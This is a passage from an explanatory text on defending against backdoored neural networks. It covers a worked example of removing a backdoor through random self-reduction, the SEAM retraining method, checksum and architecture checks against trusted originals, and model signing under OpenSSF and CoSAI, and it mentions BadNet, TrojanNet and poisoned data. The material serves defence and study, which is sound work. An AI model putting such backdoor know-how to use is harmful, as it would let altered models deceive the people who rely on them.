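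Suppose, for example, that the correct answer for any number x from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101. A supplier's model gives the right answers except on a few secret numbers, one of which is 20. The user knows that the correct rule is linear, but not that the multiplier is 3. To get the answer for 20, she picks a random number, say 57, and runs the model on 57 and on 20 + 57 = 77. It returns 70 and 29. She subtracts 70 from 29 to get −41, then adds 101 to get the correct answer, 60.

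The model never receives the number 20, so the trigger can't work. The attacker doesn't know which random numbers the user will choose, and if only a few inputs trigger the backdoor, the user is unlikely to pick one of them. The user can also repeat the calculation with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

Nobody knows a rule like this for road signs. A user can't identify a stop sign by combining a network's answers to two random pictures. The proof shows that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed, but it doesn't give users of image classifiers a practical way to remove one.

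Practical methods for removing an unknown backdoor lack such proofs. One of the TrojAI teams developed SEAM, which first retrains the network on clean pictures with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the trigger. SEAM then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled pictures. The network relearns its normal task but not its response to the trigger, because those pictures contain no examples of that response.

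### Comparing the model with a trusted original

All these methods try to judge a network by its contents. If the user has a trusted copy of the original network, or its checksum, she can check her own copy against it. This reveals an alteration in seconds, whether the attacker has retrained the network or attached TrojanNet to it.

If the user wants a fine-tuned version, the checksum won't help, but the architecture should still match, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights without adding a separate path from the input to the output. TrojAI left out attacks on the architecture for this reason. Reese and co-authors say that most users rely on well-known published designs, so a supplier would have to explain any departure from them. Checking the architecture catches TrojanNet but not a BadNet, which has the architecture the user ordered.

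As with the Caffe models, an attacker may be able to replace a checksum along with the file. A digital signature solves part of this problem, because the attacker can't sign the new file with the original publisher's key.

In April 2025, an Open Source Security Foundation working group released version 1.0 of a library that signs models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A common format followed in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The publisher lists every file in the model with its checksum and signs the whole list. The signature covers the settings as well as the weights, so an attacker can't change just the file that describes the architecture. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

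Large companies have started to use the format. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes its introduction on NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, and on Google's Kaggle, and NVIDIA says it signs each model version this way. Signing doesn't protect someone who downloads an unsigned model or never verifies the signature.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. The format accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves, according to OpenSSF (2025), so an attacker can put a valid signature on a model he has altered.

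*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, sets out three levels of signing. The first protects a model as a single sealed item. The second links it to the models and other components it depends on. At the third, the publisher adds statements in a standard form, which a company's software can check against the company's rules before accepting the model.

A valid signature at any of these levels doesn't rule out a backdoor that was there from the start. If a company unknowingly trains its road-sign classifier on poisoned pictures and signs the result, every customer will receive an unaltered copy of a BadNet. A signed record of the training data wouldn't prevent this, but if somebody later found the poisoned pictures, the company could use the record to work out which of its models to withdraw.
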